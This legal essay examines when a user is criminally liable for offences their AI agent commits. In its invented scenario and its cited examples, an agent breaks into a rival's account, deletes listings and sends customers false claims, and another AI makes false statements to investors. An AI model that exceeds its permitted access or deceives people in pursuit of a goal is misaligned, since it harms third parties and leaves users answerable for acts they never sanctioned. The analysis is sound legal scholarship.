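# Criminal intent and recklessness when a user's AI agent commits an offence

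## What makes an act a crime, and what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Its user is the person or company that gives it a task and access to these tools. An agent with a lawful task sometimes completes it unlawfully, for example by entering a stranger's account without permission, deceiving a customer or sending somebody a threat. Criminal law must then determine whether the user, who did not ask for the unlawful act, is guilty of an offence. Courts have hardly begun to answer this question. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes the issues as novel and the response of prosecutors and judges as uncertain, and starts from general rules of criminal law that long predate AI agents.

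Suppose a seller on an online marketplace gives an AI agent access to a browser, an email account and a means of payment, types "get my shop to the top of the rankings by Friday" and leaves it running overnight. The agent logs in to a rival's account with a leaked password, deletes the rival's listings and emails customers false claims. The seller had said nothing about rivals or passwords and was asleep throughout. This example is invented, but legal scholars already discuss scenarios like it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Joshua Krook, 2026) describes one in which a user sets a legal objective and the agent goes beyond the instructions and commits a crime.

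A human assistant who did these things would almost certainly have committed several offences. It is much less clear whether the seller has committed any, and much of the difficulty concerns what the seller was thinking.

### The parts of an offence

Most offences have an outward part, the actus reus, and a mental part, the mens rea. The actus reus is the act, together with any circumstances and results specified in the offence. The mens rea is the state of mind the offence requires. A prosecutor normally has to prove both, so causing harm without a culpable state of mind is usually not a crime, and neither is wishing harm without acting on it.

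The actus reus can itself be divided into parts. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a statute for US states to copy. Its definitions, reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, distinguish conduct, "attendant circumstances" and results. When the agent deletes the rival's listings, the conduct is the delete command, a circumstance is that the account belongs to somebody else who gave no permission, and a result is that the listings disappear. With the emails, the conduct is sending them, and a circumstance is that their claims are false.

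This matters because the Code applies a mental requirement to each element of an offence separately, which earlier law did not do. Scott England, in *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020), recounts how the early common law required only a general wickedness, a "vicious will", that varied little from one offence to another. Later courts sorted offences into "general intent" and "specific intent", but these labels still applied to whole offences, and critics have long found them confusing.

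English judges also put separate questions to juries. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the manual judges use to draft their directions, gives the example of a drunk defendant who is accused of walking into a stranger's house to steal and who says they thought it was their mother's. On trespass, the jury asks whether the defendant knew the house was not their mother's, or would have known if sober. On theft, it asks whether the defendant actually intended to steal something inside, drunk or not. The jury must acquit unless it is sure of both.

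This separation matters to users of agents because a seller may know that the agent will send emails to customers and still have no idea that the emails will contain lies. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a similar case. A company leaves its correspondence with investors to an AI system, which starts sending false statements because they lead to more agreements. The relevant English offence requires whoever makes the statement to know that it is false or to be reckless about whether it is. The company knew that its system was making statements but did not know of any particular one, and the Law Commission thinks that both knowledge and recklessness might be hard to prove.

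### Levels of culpability

Section 2.02 of the Code recognises four states of mind, from most to least culpable. A person can also be liable without a culpable state of mind for at least one part of the offence. The Code calls this absolute liability, while English lawyers usually call it strict liability.

| Level in the Code | In one line | Nearest English counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting to do the act or to bring about the result | Intention |
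| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | Knowledge or belief, as to facts; as to results, intention, which a jury may find where the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Recklessness: being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that one should have noticed | Negligence; for manslaughter, gross negligence |
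| Absolute liability | No culpable state of mind needed for at least one part | Strict liability |

English law matches the Code's hierarchy of mental states only roughly. English offences also use states of mind that have no separate level in that hierarchy. *Criminal intent and psychiatric evidence*, an article in the journal *BJPsych Advances*, lists dishonesty and "even mere suspicion" alongside intention and recklessness, the two that come up most often.

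In *Borden v. United States* (2021), which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court used two drivers to show the difference between the top two levels, purpose and knowledge. A driver who steers at a hated neighbour in order to hit him acts with purpose. A getaway driver acts with knowledge if he sees a pedestrian ahead and keeps going, even though he would prefer a clear road.

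In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the US Supreme Court used such messages to illustrate the levels of fault. A sender acts with purpose if they want the words to frighten, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that others will take them as a threat. A reckless sender is aware that others could read the words as threatening and sends them anyway. A negligent sender is unaware of this but should be aware. The Court saw little distance between purpose and knowledge but "a greater gap" between those two and recklessness, because a reckless person disregards a risk of harm without knowing that harm is coming.

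The distinction between recklessness and negligence may matter more for a seller who is asleep. Recklessness requires the defendant to have been aware of something, but negligence does not. A CILEx Law School (2019) manual for trainee lawyers calls negligence "more of a non-state of mind". Strict liability goes further. As Maddison and colleagues set out, English judges tell juries that a mistake of fact, however reasonable, is no defence to a strict liability offence.

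The levels are cumulative, so where recklessness is enough for conviction, proof of purpose or knowledge is also enough. The defendant does not need to know that the conduct is illegal unless the offence requires it. For example, if an offence requires knowledge only of the deletion and of whose listings were deleted, a seller who knew that the agent was deleting a competitor's listings would have no defence in believing that marketplaces allow it.

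Many statutes do not specify a state of mind. Under section 2.02(3) of the Code, if a statute specifies none for an element, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness towards that element. Scott England gives the example of a statute that punishes anyone who "damages property of another", without specifying a state of mind. A court following the Code would require recklessness about both the damage and whether the property was someone else's. The drafters thought negligence too exceptional a ground for punishment to be the default. If such a statute covered online listings, a seller who consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the agent would destroy a competitor's listing would meet the mental requirement, but one who never thought of the possibility would not.

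That protection is weaker in practice because the Code has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, and legislatures have altered it. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* is close to the original, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". But of the twenty-five states whose culpability rules owe most to the Code, Scott England found only four with a default substantially like section 2.02(3): Arkansas, Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania. New York, Montana and Oregon set the default at negligence. Connecticut, Indiana and Maine have no default provision, so an offence there requires a culpable state of mind only where its own statute prescribes one. A seller in Pennsylvania and a seller in Indiana who typed the same sentence could therefore face quite different cases under identically worded offences.

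English courts presume that an offence requires some mental state unless the law clearly indicates otherwise. LexisNexis' practitioner note *State of mind* states this rule but does not specify which mental state is required. American statutes that specify a mental state usually require more than recklessness. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, meaning that they were aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal.

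### How an agent gets from a goal to its steps

The seller in the shop case is unaware of the facts because of how agents work. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions. The model receives the goal and a description of the available tools, then produces a next step, such as a search or a click. The software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which produces another. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or something interrupts it.

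The Law Commission gives the example of an agent told to plan and book a holiday. Without being given a list of steps, the agent would split the goal into choosing a destination, searching for rooms, booking travel and keeping to a budget. It would then do these things online, including downloading the boarding passes. In the shop case, the agent might have looked up how the marketplace ranks its sellers, then studied the top-ranked shop, and come across the leaked password along the way. Because each step depends on what earlier ones turned up, much of the plan did not exist when the seller pressed enter, so the seller could not have read it all beforehand.

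The seller's sentence is also only one of several influences on what the agent does. The developer first trains the model, which gives it general tendencies, including how readily it refuses a request. The developer then usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Krook describes the agent as sitting inside a "nested set of instructions" from two or more parties. Other companies may also adapt the model to a special purpose or build it into a product before it reaches the user. The user provides the task and the access, which in the shop case means one sentence, a browser, an email account and some money.

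Safeguards in the outer layers can catch a user who asks for something illegal, but they have less to catch when the request is innocent, as it is when a seller wants to be first in a ranking. The trouble starts later, in steps that the user did not write. Krook gives several reasons why an agent may depart from its user's instructions: its training may have left it with aims that differ from the user's (misalignment), it may treat something it made up as fact (hallucination), it may make an error, or a third party may have hidden instructions in material that the agent reads (prompt injection). Anyone assigning blame would see these causes as very different, but the seller, asleep while the agent works, cannot tell them apart.

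A user could in principle watch every step, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why many do not. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. People click "approve" so often that they stop reading the requests, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users can turn off all the permission prompts, but Anthropic describes this as unsafe in most situations. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions that the company had published by February 2026. The longest sessions without interruption ran past forty minutes, and experienced users tended to let the agent proceed without checking each action. The same users interrupted more often when something looked odd, so not checking each action did not mean that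 they had stopped paying attention.

A model may respond differently to the same input, as Just Security points out, so an agent's past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what it will do next. A record of the agent's steps shows what it did, but not necessarily why. Even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and the Law Commission warns that the model's own explanation is unreliable.

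### Who can be guilty

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, as the Law Commission explains. The Model Penal Code's definitions support the same conclusion. A "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, and an "act" is a bodily movement, which the seller made at the keyboard but the agent did not.

A court therefore looks for the guilty mind in a person or a company. Something in the agent's working may look very much like knowledge that the password was stolen, or like a plan to mislead customers, but the Law Commission is clear that only the relevant person's knowledge matters. A prosecutor therefore cannot combine the seller's wish to be first with the agent's apparent awareness of how it was pursuing that goal to establish one guilty mind. If no person or company had the required state of mind, the result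 is a liability gap, meaning harm that would be a crime if a person did it but for which a court can convict nobody. Such a gap is not automatically a defect, because the law already leaves a great deal of harm unpunished when people cause it without fault.

So the same instruction, causing the same damage to the rival, may lead to different verdicts depending on the seller's state of mind. One seller wants the competitor's listings gone, and perhaps keeps the instruction vague for that reason. Another would rather win honestly but has seen the agent cut corners before, suspects it may do so again, and leaves it running overnight anyway. A third never considers that a program for running a shop could break into anything.

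A seller who wants the crime committed clearly has a guilty mind, and using an agent mainly changes how hard that is to prove. This discussion concerns sellers who suspect a crime and those to whom the possibility never occurs. A seller who suspected a crime may have been reckless or wilfully blind, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of what one strongly suspects. A seller who suspected nothing can be guilty only of an offence of negligence or strict liability.

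## Whose act it is when the agent acts

A seller's state of mind matters only if the seller has done something that an offence forbids. In the shop case, the seller typed a sentence and went to bed, and neither act is a crime. To convict, a prosecutor has to connect the agent's break-in, deletions and emails to the seller, and can try to do so in two ways.

One approach is to treat the agent as a tool. On this view, a seller whose software enters an account has entered the account, just as a burglar who forces a window with a crowbar has forced the window. The other approach is to treat starting the agent as the seller's only act and everything afterwards as its consequence, as when somebody releases the handbrake of a lorry parked on a hill. The prosecutor must then prove that the act caused the consequence.

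The right approach depends largely on the verb in the offence. If a statute punishes anyone who damages property, almost any act that causes the damage is enough. If it punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer or "makes" a false statement, the prosecutor must show that the seller did the accessing or made the statement. Some statutes avoid this difficulty, such as section 1 of England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which applies to a person who "causes a computer to perform any function" with intent to obtain access that the person knows to be unauthorised. Typing a prompt plainly causes a computer to perform a function, so the argument under that section is mostly about intent and knowledge. The main American federal statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation. In 2026 an appeals court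 had to decide who does the accessing when an agent visits a website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In 2025 the AI startup Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Judge Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to have the browser disclose when an agent was controlling it, a disclosure that would have let Amazon block it.

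Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute, both criminal laws that also let victims bring civil claims. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, which restrains a defendant while the case continues. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

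On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which may fill in a customer's address at checkout without anyone thinking Apple is the shopper. It argued that the software had no intent apart from what the user directed it to do, so any intent was the user's. Amazon replied that the Assistant acted autonomously, far beyond what a browser does, and that its actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it.

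The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and set the injunction aside. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that word as covering people and companies. They held that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", and that the user had used it to enter Amazon's computers. In the court's view, Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. The court reached the same conclusion under the California statute, even though that law also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed.

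Although this was a civil case, its reasoning extends to prosecutions because courts read the CFAA the same way in both. The judges therefore also relied on the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They noted that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers guilty of conspiring with Perplexity or aiding it, and doubted that Congress would have wanted this.

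The ruling is narrow. Cooley points out that the judges were assessing Amazon's chances on the evidence so far and did not finally decide the case. They did not consider whether the access was authorised. Smith confines the holding to the meaning of "access" and to the technology described in the filings, and leaves open whether other evidence could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. Lawyers advising companies have stressed that much depended on the product's design. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the analysis may change for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly, or that acts with more autonomy and less direction from its user.

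Amazon asked for a rehearing, and a software industry association supported it in a brief arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of having told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depends on how the Assistant works, so new evidence about that could lead to a different result.

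### Access that the user never asked for

The customers in that case had sent the Assistant to Amazon. But the seller in the shop case never sent an agent to the rival's account, so it is doubtful whether the court's reasoning applies to the seller.

Part of the argument holds even when the agent's behaviour is surprising, because if only a person can access a computer, that remains true whatever the agent does. Someone whose drill slips and goes through a neighbour's wall has still drilled the hole, and a prosecutor could likewise argue that a seller whose agent gets into the wrong account has still accessed it. On this view, the seller's surprise bears on mens rea but not on whose act it was.

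But the court was choosing between two candidates for who had accessed the computer, one of whom had asked for the visit. It did not have to consider whether, on other facts, nobody had accessed it at all. Smith describes the user as having the Assistant's help "to carry out specific acts", and says the agent could not work wholly independently because it relied on the user's direction. The agent in the shop case, by contrast, worked for hours from a single sentence of instruction. The seller could also invoke the rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity, and Perplexity's argument about intent. Under that argument, software has no intent beyond what its user directs, so it has no intent to break in if its user did not direct a break-in.

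*When the machine gets you in trouble*, an internetcases commentary on the case, proposes looking for a "volitional nexus", a connection between a person's purposeful conduct and the particular act of the machine that has legal consequences. The idea comes from a 1995 copyright case in which a user posted allegedly infringing material to an online discussion group, and computers belonging to Netcom, an intermediary, copied it automatically. The court did not treat Netcom as a direct infringer because nothing Netcom had chosen to do was closely enough connected with that copying.

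The commentary suggests that courts are weighing how specifically the human defined the objective, whether the system was general-purpose or built to produce the unlawful outcome, and how far the event resulted from ordinary, foreseeable use. It uses these factors mainly to separate users from the companies that serve them, but they can also be applied to the seller. The seller defined the goal precisely and left the means completely open. According to internetcases, there is a meaningful connection even where the agent chooses the means, because it is pursuing the user's objective. That counts against the seller. The third factor may help the seller, because entering a stranger's account with a leaked password is hardly ordinary use of a shopping or marketing tool. And if the connection must be with the particular act, the seller is much more closely connected to the agent's searches on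 how rankings work than to the break-in.

For the CFAA offence, whose act it was may make little difference to a seller who foresaw nothing, because the statute also requires the access to be intentional. It matters more for offences of negligence or strict liability, where the user's main defence may be that the act was not theirs. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity itself is not liable. The judges wanted to avoid making criminals of customers, but they protected Perplexity by deciding that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon.

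### Causing a result

If the agent's acts are consequences of the seller's act, the prosecutor must prove causation in two stages.

A defendant's conduct is a factual cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. In *R v White* (1910), a man put poison in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure that the poison had not caused. He was guilty of attempted murder, not murder, because she would have died anyway. The seller's conduct clearly meets this test, because the rival's listings would still be there without the prompt. However, the test is so broad that the conduct of the developer who trained the model and of whoever leaked the password may meet it too.

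To find legal causation, English courts require the defendant's conduct to have contributed more than minimally to the result, though it need not be the only or main cause. In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered an uninsured driver whose driving had been faultless. Another motorist, who had taken heroin, veered across the road, hit his car and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured. The collision would not have happened if he had stayed at home, but the court held that this was not enough, because the offence required some fault in the driving that contributed to the death. A seller might similarly argue that setting the agent a lawful task made the result possible but did not legally cause it. The comparison is imperfect because the driver who swerved was a stranger to Hughes, while the agent in the shop case was the seller's own.

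### Whether an agent's choice can break the chain

A later event can break the chain of causation between an act and a result, and the clearest example is another person's free choice. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. The law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, so injecting the heroin was Bosque's own act, and Kennedy had not caused it. The usual formula, from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by a second person relieves the first of responsibility. This holds even if the first person foresaw the act, as Kennedy almost certainly did, because Bosque had asked him for the syringe.

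If an agent's choice counted as an act of this sort, users would almost never cause what their agents decide to do, even when they expected it. The comparison has some merit. The agent in the shop case had several ways to raise the shop's ranking, most of them lawful, and it chose a break-in that the seller had neither suggested nor known about. If a human assistant had chosen the break-in, that choice would ordinarily mean that the seller did not cause the damage. The two situations look much alike to the seller, and it may seem unfair to hold the seller responsible for the machine's decision but not for the human's.

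The reasons behind *Kennedy*, however, weigh against treating an AI agent's decision as breaking the chain of causation. The rule respects a person's autonomy and places responsibility on that person, but an AI agent cannot bear responsibility. The Lords recognised that the rule does not apply in the same way to children, to people who are not fully responsible, or to people acting under duress, deception or mistake, even though they all make choices in some sense. If a deceived adult's decision does not break the chain, it would be odd if a program's did. The same reasoning underlies the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person can commit an offence through somebody who is not guilty of it.

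This second argument seems better, but it does not settle every case against the user. Events that are not choices can also break the chain of causation if they are extraordinary enough. In *Empress Car Co v National Rivers Authority* (1998), an unknown person opened the unlocked tap of a company's diesel tank and the oil ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that only an extraordinary event would have excused the company, and that common kinds of vandalism are ordinary. In *Kennedy* the Lords limited this approach to human interventions to pollution cases. For interventions by a machine, however, a test of what is ordinary seems more natural than a test of free will. A court might then hold that a seller caused a misleading advertisement, which is a fairly predictable result of telling software to sell harder,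 but did not cause a bizarre act with no visible relation to the task. What counts as ordinary would also change as people learned more about how agents behave.

The result can differ again where the agent follows instructions that a third party has hidden in a web page. The third party may have acted freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, which is what *Kennedy* requires. Two sellers could therefore type the same prompt and their agents could delete the same listings, but only the seller whose agent did so without outside interference would have caused the damage.

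### Unforeseen results under the Model Penal Code

American states that follow the Model Penal Code have a more explicit test. Section 2.03 first requires "but for" causation. If the offence requires purpose or knowledge, the result must also be within what the defendant wanted or contemplated. If it requires recklessness, the result must be within the risk the defendant was aware of, and if it requires negligence, within the risk the defendant should have been aware of.

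The Code's causation requirement can generally be met even if the harm falls on a different person or different property than expected, or is less serious than expected. It can also be met if the harm comes about in an unexpected way, provided the harm is of the same kind and "not too remote or accidental" to have a just bearing on liability. Suppose the seller was aware of a risk that the agent would wreck one rival's listings by flooding the marketplace with false complaints. If the agent instead wrecked them with a stolen password, or wrecked a different rival's listings, the harm would be of the same kind, and the seller probably could not escape liability by disputing causation. If the seller was aware only of a risk that customers would receive exaggerated emails, the destruction of somebody's data would fall outside that risk because it is a different kind of harm.

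For offences of absolute liability, where there may be no relevant state of mind to compare, section 2.03 requires the result to be a "probable consequence" of the conduct. This gives some protection to a user whose agent did something highly improbable. New Jersey's version adds a test of whether the result was too dependent on "another's volitional act". The drafters presumably had people in mind, so a seller relying on those words would have to persuade a court that a program can count as "another".

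Section 2.03 deals with results, so it can help decide whether the seller caused the loss of the listings, but not who "accessed" the account. The two approaches may therefore lead to different conclusions about different parts of the same night.

### The state of mind at the time of the act

The guilty mind and the guilty act must also coincide. If a user's last act was to send a prompt at eleven in the evening, the state of mind that counts is normally the one the user had then. If the seller sent the prompt while aware of a serious risk that the agent would hack somebody, the two coincided, even though the seller was asleep when the agent broke in at three. In the same way, it makes no difference whether a poisoner is asleep when the victim drinks. If the seller suspected nothing when sending the prompt, learning the truth the next morning does not make the prompt a crime.

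To commit the offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the defendant must know that the intended access is unauthorised "at the time when he causes the computer to perform the function".

A change of heart is not necessarily a defence either. In *R v Jakeman* (1983), a woman checked in suitcases containing cannabis for a journey to London. She said she then gave up the plan and abandoned them on the way, but officials in Paris sent them on. The Court of Appeal upheld her conviction because what mattered was her state of mind when she did the acts that brought about the importation. A seller who hoped the agent would sabotage a rival, and later regretted it but did not stop the agent, would be in a similar position.

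The harder case is a seller who starts innocently, then reads in the log that the agent is inside the rival's account and does nothing. Typing "carry on" or approving the next step would be a new act with a guilty mind, but doing nothing might not be an act at all. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968), a driver stopped his car on a policeman's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused to move it. The court upheld his assault conviction by treating driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act, so his later intention was enough. One judge dissented because Fagan had done nothing after the wheel came to rest.

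A prosecutor could describe an agent's run in the same way, as one act that lasts as long as the seller keeps the agent running. This argument is more convincing when the agent works on the seller's own computer, through accounts the seller has left open, than when it works on a company's servers after a single request. The seller would answer that the act ended when they sent the prompt and only its effects continued. In English law, a prosecutor could also rely on the duty to undo a danger one has created, which belongs with the question of supervision.

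### The Random Darknet Shopper

A Swiss art project raised many of these issues a decade before agents became common. In 2014 the artists' group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper for an exhibition in St. Gallen. The program had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week. It chose an item at random from Agora, a hidden online market that openly sold drugs and forgeries, and had it posted to the gallery. The artists displayed its purchases, which included trainers, cigarettes, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

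In January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the public prosecutor of St. Gallen seized the work, including the ecstasy pills. Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case and returned everything except the pills, which the authorities destroyed. The artists announced that they and the bot had been "cleared of all charges", but there had been no trial, and the bot could not have been a defendant in one.

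According to the artists, the prosecutor accepted in the order dropping the case that possessing the ecstasy was a reasonable way to prompt public debate, and that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified showing the drugs despite a small risk to others. The prosecutor did not drop the case on the ground that a program had made the purchase. One of the artists, Domagoj Smoljo, had told CNBC that they were responsible for everything the bot did because they had executed the code.

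Their position was also weaker than the seller's. They had picked the market, though not the ecstasy itself, and a weekly random choice on Agora was quite likely to produce drugs eventually. Once the pills arrived, people possessed and displayed them, so a prosecutor could have built a case on possession without establishing who had bought them.

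## Committing a crime through an innocent agent

A person can commit a crime by getting somebody else to carry it out unknowingly. If a man gives a nurse a syringe of poison, tells her it is a vaccine, and the patient she injects dies, he is guilty of murder and she has committed no crime. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, meaning a person without guilt through whom someone else commits an offence. Some scholars have suggested that an AI agent is in the nurse's position and its user in the man's. If so, a prosecutor in the shop case could treat the break-in and the deletions as the seller's own acts, but would still have to prove that the seller had a guilty mind.

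### The English cases

The doctrine grew out of poisoning cases. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) starts with *Saunders and Archer* (1575), in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, and later writers have described the wife as his innocent agent. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, telling her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and put the bottle away. Her five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose, and the mother was guilty of murder even though the nurse had not given the poison as planned.

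By the late nineteenth century the courts were also applying the idea to crimes of dishonesty. The defendant in *R v Butt* (1884) gave false information to his employer's bookkeeper, who entered it in the books in good faith. The court convicted Butt of falsifying the accounts himself.

The courts needed this doctrine because of a gap in the law on accessories. An accessory is someone who helps or encourages another person, the principal, to commit an offence. Under the older common law, nobody could be an accessory unless the principal was guilty, so if the bookkeeper was innocent, Butt could not be guilty of helping him. Treating Butt as the principal avoided an unwanted acquittal. Alldridge takes a rather cynical view of this history and regards the doctrine as a trick that prosecutors use as a last resort.

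The best-known modern case, *R v Cogan and Leak*, came before the Court of Appeal in 1975 and appears in the law reports for 1976. Leak got his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, knowing that she did not consent. Cogan said he had thought she did. The jury convicted Cogan of rape because, as Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* explains, it found his belief unreasonable, and it convicted Leak of aiding and abetting him. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction, since an honest belief in consent was then a defence even if it was unreasonable. (Krook is mistaken in reporting that prosecutors did not charge Cogan.)

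The court upheld Leak's conviction. According to the judgment excerpted in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, Cogan's lack of a guilty mind did not matter because Leak was using him "as a means to procure a criminal purpose". The judges added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the principal, acting through Cogan, even though the law at that time did not treat a husband's own act as rape. That remark made the case famous as an example of innocent agency, but Alldridge points out that the decision itself rests on Leak having procured Cogan's act as an accessory.

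### How statutes state the rule

Legislatures and law reformers elsewhere have put the rule in writing, with differences that matter for software.

| Provision | Whose act the defendant answers for | Link between defendant and act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | That of an innocent or irresponsible person | The defendant "causes" that person to engage in the conduct | Whatever culpability the offence requires |
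| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. section 2(b) | Any "act to be done", with no mention of who does it | The defendant "willfully causes" it | Wilfulness, together with what the offence requires |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | That of "another person" | The defendant "procures" the conduct | A fault element for each physical element of the offence |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | That of "another" | The defendant commits the offence "through" the other | Intention, unless the offence expressly punishes negligence |

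All four provisions treat a person who acts through an intermediary as a perpetrator in their own right. The Australian section does not require the intermediary to be innocent. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for practitioners, describes the section's heading as a familiar label that does not limit how the section applies.

### The argument for AI agents

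The Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy is usually credited with proposing to extend the doctrine to AI. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of liability, including "perpetration-via-another". As Kingston (2018) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, when a child, a mentally incapable person or an animal does something criminal on instruction, whoever gave the instruction is guilty, as when an owner orders a dog to attack somebody. Hallevy treats the AI program as the innocent agent and either its programmer or its user as the perpetrator.

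For a user, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person who brings about the actus reus through an agent that cannot be guilty has committed the actus reus.
2. An AI agent cannot be guilty, and for this purpose it is like a child or an animal.
3. The user caused the agent to do the act.
4. The user had the mens rea of the offence.
5. The user is therefore guilty of the offence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The old cases support the general rule, at least for killings, but each of the other premises can be false.

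### Whether an innocent agent must be a person

Most of the statutory wording does not fit an AI agent. The Model Penal Code and the Australian section both refer to another person, and software is not a person. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, likewise covers crimes committed "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Section 2(b) of the US federal code fits better because it requires only that the defendant caused an act, whoever or whatever performed it.

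American common law is more flexible. *Accomplice Liability*, part of an American treatise on criminal law, describes an "innocent-instrumentality rule" that covers non-human agents as well as people. In its example, a man who trains his dog to fetch the neighbour's newspaper every morning, and keeps the paper, is guilty of theft as the principal. The treatise compares the dog to a gun, since nobody would say that a gun committed a murder and the person who fired it was its accomplice.

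Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reaches the same result without the innocent-agent doctrine. In Coco's view, an innocent agent is a person whom somebody uses like an instrument, whereas an AI system is an instrument, so a commander who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians has killed them directly. Coco adds that the distinction has little practical effect, because the commander is a perpetrator on either view. The Ninth Circuit similarly described Perplexity's Assistant as "a tool, not a person".

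One objection is that "tool" poorly describes a system that makes its own plans. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that civil liability law assumes either a simple tool under somebody's control or an independent person who can answer for their own acts, and that modern AI is neither. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the user's agent sets up several further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. This seems a fair description of the problem, but it bears mainly on what the user caused and foresaw, and it doesn't make the agents people who can answer for their own acts.

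A seller who planned the break-in would therefore gain little by proving that the agent is not a person, because the prosecutor would instead allege that the seller did the act with a tool. Proving that the agent is not a person could still help a defendant charged under a narrowly worded offence. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), an English court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered the land himself. If "accesses a computer" has a similarly narrow meaning, a user who sends an agent into an account has not accessed it. Alldridge, who discussed burglary by robot in 1990, thinks *Pratt* was right but acknowledges that the two leading textbooks on theft disagree.

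### Whether the user caused the act

General rules of causation may connect the seller to what the agent did, but some provisions on innocent agency require a closer connection. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a defendant "procures" conduct in Australian law only by intentionally bringing it about. In the department's example, a passenger who openly buys a driver drinks has helped with the driver's drunk-driving offence, while one who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's drink has procured it.

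The requirement of intention could protect the seller in the shop case from liability for the break-in but not for the false emails. Suppose the seller told the agent to email customers and suspected that it might exaggerate. The seller intended the emails, so the Australian section could make them the seller's conduct, assuming that a court would overlook the word "person". If the offence requires only recklessness about whether a statement is false, the suspicion may then be enough. But the seller never intended the agent to enter a rival's account and so did not procure the break-in, even if the seller had thought it might happen.

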